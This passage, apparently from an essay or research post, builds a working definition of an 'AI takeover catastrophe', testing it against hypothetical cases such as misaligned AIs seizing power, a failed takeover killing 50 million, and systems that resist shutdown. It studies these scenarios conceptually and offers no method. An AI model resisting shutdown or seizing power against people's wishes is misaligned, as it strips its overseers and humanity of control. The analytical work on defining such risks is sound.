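| White House Accord (2026), as Mascellino describes it | none | covers alignment and unintended access to systems |

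Case B, with 50 million deaths, is far above every number in the table. Case C is harder to classify because nobody dies. A prosecutor in California would have to argue that by taking over the economy the AIs had caused more than $1 billion in loss of property. The wording might well allow this argument, but "loss of property" would be a poor description of what people had lost.

A law against takeover could avoid the problem by banning steps towards it, such as releasing a system that resists shutdown, without requiring proof that the result would be a catastrophe. People who disagree about whether case C is a disaster could all support such a law if they don't want to be ruled by AIs without their consent.

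### Building a working definition

A research definition can be looser than a legal one, but it should make clear which of its parts are firm. A definition of an AI takeover catastrophe has to specify who seizes power, how much they seize, against whose wishes, how reversible the seizure is, and what harm results.

For an event to count as an AI takeover, one or more misaligned AI systems must end up with the power, with or without a common plan. If people use obedient AIs to seize power, as in case F, that is a human takeover.

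To count as a takeover, AIs must hold effectively all power over civilisation, a condition that has borderline cases. One is Bales's example, in which people govern the Earth and AIs settle the rest of the galaxy. Soon after the split, people would still run nearly all of civilisation. A million years later they might run a billionth of it, although nobody had taken anything from them.

In a takeover, the people who held the power have not agreed to give it up. Forethought treats a handover of control to AI as a possible moment of lock-in whether it is voluntary or involuntary, but only an involuntary handover is a takeover. Consent can also be partial. If a president gives an AI permanent command of the armed forces without asking parliament or the voters, only the president has agreed, and everyone else has lost their say. It is reasonable to call this a takeover of the power that the president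 had no right to give away.

The definition should not require a takeover to be permanent, since one that collapsed after thirty years could still have killed a billion people. But anyone describing a scenario should still say whether they assume people could realistically regain control.

Any one of three harms should be enough for an AI takeover to count as a catastrophe: at least 10 million deaths, suffering on a cosmic scale, or the loss of most of the expected value of the long-term future. The death figure is a convention, and a researcher with a good reason could use a tenth of humanity instead. People who use the definition should state their moral assumptions. They should also state the date from which they measure the loss of value, so that a takeover everyone expected can still count.

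An AI takeover catastrophe is an event in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power over civilisation, against the wishes of the people who held it. The event must also kill at least 10 million people, cause suffering on a cosmic scale, or destroy most of the expected value that the long-term future had at a stated earlier date.

| Case | AI takeover? | One of the three harms? | Result |
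|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone dies | yes | yes, deaths | catastrophe |
| B: failed takeover, 50 million deaths | no | yes, deaths | outside the definition |
| C: comfort without influence | yes | depends on how much self-government matters | open |
| D: vast numbers of suffering minds | yes | yes, suffering | catastrophe |
| E: humanity dies out, AIs flourish | yes | yes if the AIs kill people; otherwise depends on whether human survival matters | partly open |
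| F: a small group rules for ever | no | depends on how the group seizes power and rules | outside the definition |

Cases B and F fall outside the definition but could still be harmful. Each needs its own name because it would involve different people and precautions.

Adding the permanent loss of self-government as a fourth harm would settle case C, because every irreversible takeover would then be a catastrophe by definition. Someone drafting a treaty might prefer this definition because it is simple and cautious. It is a poor choice for research, because it would reduce a serious disagreement about what makes a future good to a choice of words. Someone who cared only about well-being would have to call a future catastrophic even if they thought it was excellent.

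One could resolve case E in the same way, by counting human extinction as a harm even when the AIs kill nobody. This has the same drawback, because it would settle by definition whether human survival matters in itself.
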